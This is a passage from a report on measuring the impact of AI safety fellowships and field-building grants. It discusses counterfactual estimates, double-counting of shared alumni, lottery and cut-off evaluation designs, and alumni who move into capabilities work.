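Sempere relied mostly on brief internet searches, and some grantees told him they had produced work he could not find. Finding that a project went as expected also does not show that the grant caused the result. One grantee made videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere could not tell whether the videos had produced researchers or donors, which he pointed out was the outcome that mattered.

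AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together on research projects, commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. In an appeal for funding, the camp reported a preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. That is cheap if true, but the figure can be no more accurate than the estimate of how many participants would have become researchers anyway.

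The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, made such estimates explicit in models it published in 2023. The unit in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* is roughly a year of full-time work by an average research scientist on a suitably relevant topic. The benefit of a programme is the number of these years with it minus the number without it. In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten students. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years, which gives

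10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years.

This assumes that none of their research would have been relevant without the programme. If half of it would have been, the benefit falls to 5.8.

The full model's estimates were 340 research years per million dollars for undergraduate research stipends and 4.7 for a fellowship for high school students. Its creators said that most of the inputs were guesses made after "a short moment of thought". They also assumed that research loses 20 per cent of its value for each year of delay, so a year of work done a decade from now counts for 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of a year today. At 30 per cent, which they also found plausible, it would count for 3 per cent. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the same approach to a prize, a workshop and a social event.

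Groups that build the field of AI governance often report activities rather than outcomes. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports €2.4 million of new funding in 2025 and a record 325 proposals for one programme that made 15 grants. The proposals show that many organisations want money for this work, but not that earlier grants strengthened the field.

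### What participants think they would have done otherwise

Evaluators of fellowships usually estimate the counterfactual by asking the fellows. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 78 per cent of those who answered a question about their publications said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The combined figure is of little use to a funder, since "possibly" could mean a 10 per cent chance.

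Former fellows may overstate the difference a programme made because they are grateful, want it to keep its funding, or prefer to believe they spent the time well. They also cannot know what would have happened if they had been turned down. They might have joined another fellowship or gone straight into a research job. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done instead, half chose independent research.

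The bias can go the other way, because people like to credit their own talent for their success. Halving these answers is therefore not a reliable way to correct them.

A fellowship can check how well applicants predict what they would do if rejected. Suppose it asks 200 applicants, before making any decisions, how likely they are to be working in AI safety two years later if rejected, and the average answer is 30 per cent. If it then rejects 160 of them and 80 of those are working in the field two years later, the actual rate is 50 per cent. The rejected applicants underestimated their chances, and the accepted ones probably did too. This check works better for fellowships than the similar one does for policy grants, because a fellowship rejects many more people than a funder rejects campaigns.

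A funder wants to know what the field would have lost without the whole programme, but even a completely accurate answer from a fellow covers only that fellow. If she had declined her place, the next person on the list would have taken it.

### One researcher, claimed by two programmes

Clay found that 21.5 per cent of the alumni he studied had attended at least one other fellowship. He found 13 links between two governance fellowships, GovAI and ERA, and each could count the fellows they shared as its own successes.

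Suppose 100 people attend a research camp and then a fellowship. Each person's chance of becoming a researcher is 20 per cent with neither programme, 40 per cent with only the camp, 50 per cent with only the fellowship, and 80 per cent with both. About 80 become researchers, and the two programmes together are responsible for about 60 of them.

| How the credit is worked out | Camp | Fellowship | Total |
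|---|---|---|---|
| Each claims every participant who became a researcher | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Each claims those who would not have done so without it | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Each gets its average contribution over both possible orders | 25 | 35 | 60 |

The first method counts everybody twice and includes people who needed no help. The second compares 80 with what would have happened if only the other programme had existed, so it credits both programmes with the benefit of their combination. The third is the Shapley value, which Sempere mentions because the maker of the videos also had other income. It credits the camp with 25 researchers, the average of the 20 it would add if it came first and the 30 it would add if it came second.

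Shapley values add up to the correct total, but they can mislead a funder who is deciding what to cut. If the fellowship will continue anyway, closing the camp loses 30 researchers, not 25. If both might close, the relevant figure is 60. An evaluator who reports only one programme's number should say which other programmes they assume would run anyway. Programmes could also compare alumni lists, under suitable privacy rules, to find out how many people they share.

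### Drawing lots among borderline applicants

Evaluators can randomly assign places on a fellowship, even though they cannot randomly assign a whole field. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. Some rejected applicants were probably almost as good as some who got in.

A fellowship could admit its clear favourites as usual, pick 40 applicants it finds hard to separate, and draw lots for the last 20 places. Two years later, an evaluator would look up what all 40 were doing. Suppose 12 of the 20 admitted by lot and 8 of the 20 turned down work in the field. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −10 to 50 points. Pooling five cohorts with the same result would narrow the interval to between 6 and 34.

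The lottery does not measure the effect on the clear favourites, who might have succeeded without help or might benefit most. A publication list from Abt Global (2018), an American research firm, includes a design for this problem, Preferred Applicant Random Assignment. Staff mark the people they would normally choose and give them better odds in the draw, for example a 90 per cent chance of a place, compared with 30 per cent for other qualified applicants. The evaluator compares winners with losers within each group. Few mentors may agree to this, because they would sometimes lose a person they wanted.

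Strict tests of support for researchers can fail to find a benefit. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* examines a Dutch grant that pays new PhDs to work abroad, and reports no significant effect on any scientific outcome studied. Another team had found benefits from a different mobility grant, so funders cannot assume that one programme's results apply to another.

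### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

If a fellowship refuses to select applicants by lottery, an evaluator can compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out. The two groups should be similar apart from admission. This comparison requires the right cut-off, and the most obvious one at MATS would fail.

MATS scored applicants, and roughly the top 600 went on to apply to individual mentors. But those just above the cutoff rarely became fellows. None of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants to its empirical research track who advanced in the usual way appeared on any mentor's ranked list. An evaluator who compared applicants just above and just below the cutoff would be comparing two groups of rejected applicants. Some applicants below the cutoff also advanced by other routes, such as doing well on a coding test.

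The mentors' lists provide a better cut-off. The evaluator could compare the last person on each list to receive an offer with the first person to miss out, which would give 60 pairs from 60 lists. But the mentor preferred one person in each pair, so part of any later difference may reflect ability. Asking mentors to mark near-ties, and choosing between those candidates by coin toss, would solve this.

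Either design needs the same information about both groups. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker with 584 entries on its fellows' papers and citations. Papers are public, so an evaluator could look up rejected applicants' papers the same way, without depending on who answers a survey.

Rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 returning applicants, about 26 per cent of the 2026 total. Others will join a different fellowship. The evaluator should keep everyone in the group to which the first decision assigned them, because dropping rejected people who later got in would remove some of the most determined applicants from the rejected group. The result is the effect of an offer when other offers are available, which is what a funder of one more fellowship needs to know. It does not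 show what would happen if all the fellowships closed.

Writing a proposal may get applicants interested in the subject, even if they are rejected. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) compares grant winners with both rejected applicants and similar researchers who never applied. An evaluation of a fellowship could also include non-applicants, although people who choose not to apply are probably less interested to begin with.

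### What a lottery would miss

Suppose a field has 30 jobs for 200 equally good people. A fellowship admits half of them by lottery, and employers then hire 20 winners and 10 losers. The fellowship made winners twice as likely as losers to be hired, but the field would have had 30 researchers without it. It helped the field only if the people hired became better at the work, or if employers created jobs because they could find trained people.

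A lottery can also understate a programme's effect. If winners write a good textbook or start an organisation that hires losers, both groups benefit and the difference between them shrinks. One respondent told MATS that Apollo Research, one of the groups with an agreement to assess OpenAI from the inside, would not exist without the fellowship. Such successes are rare, so a lottery is unlikely to detect them. If each winner has a 1 in 100 chance of founding an important organisation, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 winners will.

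An evaluator has to look for evidence of effects like these in the history of a single case. For Apollo, the evaluator could ask when the founders met, whether they had planned the organisation before the fellowship, and who else offered them money. To judge the field's standing, the evaluator could track how often outsiders cite its work and compare this with citation rates in neighbouring subjects that had no such programmes.

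New people may also add to the risks they came to reduce. Three respondents told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Clay estimated that about 30 of the alumni he studied, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading laboratories outside the safety teams. Some would have gone there anyway, since 41 per cent of the summer 2023 fellows told MATS that they might otherwise have worked at a technology company. The fellowships may therefore have moved people towards capabilities work or away from it.

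A very large lottery could show which it is. To detect a rise from 2 to 4 per cent reliably, an evaluator would need about 1,100 people in each group, and the winners alone would fill more than nine MATS cohorts. Programmes could reach that number sooner by pooling their results.

The funder would still have to decide how much harm a capabilities researcher does. Suppose a fellowship adds 20 safety researchers and three capabilities researchers. It does more good than harm only if each capabilities researcher does less than 6.7 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. Evaluators should therefore report the number of safety and capabilities researchers separately, instead of a single total for people "working in AI", so that funders who disagree about the harm can each calculate the net effect.
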